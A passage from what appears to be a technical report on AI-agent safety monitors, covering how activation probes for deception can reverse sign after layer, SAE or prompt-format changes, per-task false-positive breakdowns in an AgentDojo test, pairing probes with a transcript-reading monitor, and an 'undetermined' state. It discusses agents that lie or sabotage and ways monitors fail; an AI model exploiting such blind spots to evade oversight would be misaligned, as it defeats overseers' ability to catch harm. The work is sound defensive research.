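This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, out of 216. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. Matching the prompts incorrectly made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from the correspondence between the two models.

The method also preserves the sign, along with any mistake in the original label, because it ties each new activation to an old one. An operator who uses it should still rerun the known harmful cases.

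Other changes require new anchors. Moving a monitor to a deeper layer can reverse it. In the study by Moustafa and colleagues, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.64 on wrong-answer lies at the earlier layer and 0.31 at the later one. Retraining an SAE changes the order of its features, so feature 14971 in the new dictionary may have nothing to do with deception. A new prompt format can change the direction that separates true from false statements. In each case the operator needs enough anchors to determine the sign again, and after a format change they have to be in the new format.

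### Results for each kind of input

As with the test grid for truth directions, the operator should report the AUROC separately for each language, task and kind of behavior, along with the catch rate at the live threshold.

False positives need the same breakdown. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-based detector had an overall false-positive rate of 2.7%. Its two false alarms both came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%. All the successful detections at that threshold also came from Slack tasks, so the overall figures are little evidence of how well the monitors worked on other tasks.

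### A second detector

A second detector can reveal a reversal if it doesn't share the first one's labels, anchors or training data. A language model that reads the agent's transcript is a good choice because it doesn't depend on a direction in activation space. The comparison in *Telling FIBS* suggests that a text monitor alone would miss sabotage that a probe can catch, which is a reason to run both.

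Comparing the two monitors' scores on all episodes would show almost nothing, because harmful episodes are so rare. The operator would learn more from the first monitor's scores on the episodes that the second one flags. If the second is as good as the correct monitor in the example, about 6 of its 106 alarms are harmful episodes. If the two also make independent errors, a correct first monitor would give the 106 flagged episodes an average score of about 0.13, and a reversed one about −0.13. Chance moves this average by about 0.11 in one batch but only 0.035 over ten, so ten batches are enough to show its sign.

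Reviewers can also read the episodes that the second detector flags and confirm which ones are harmful. The confirmed episodes then become anchors from the monitor's actual use, which are more useful than invented test cases.

### When the monitor should report "undetermined"

If a screen only counts alarms, the operator can't tell a monitor that found nothing to flag from one that can't classify a case. The operator therefore needs a separate "undetermined" state for when the anchors give conflicting results, the known harmful cases score too low, the model has changed since the last check, or an input belongs to an untested type.

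In Gao's fourth task, only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% threshold or the 59 needed for a 5% one. The procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success, because the lack of alarms provided no evidence about whether the agent was behaving safely. The monitor's AUROC was 0.87, so its ranking could still help reviewers decide which episodes to read first.
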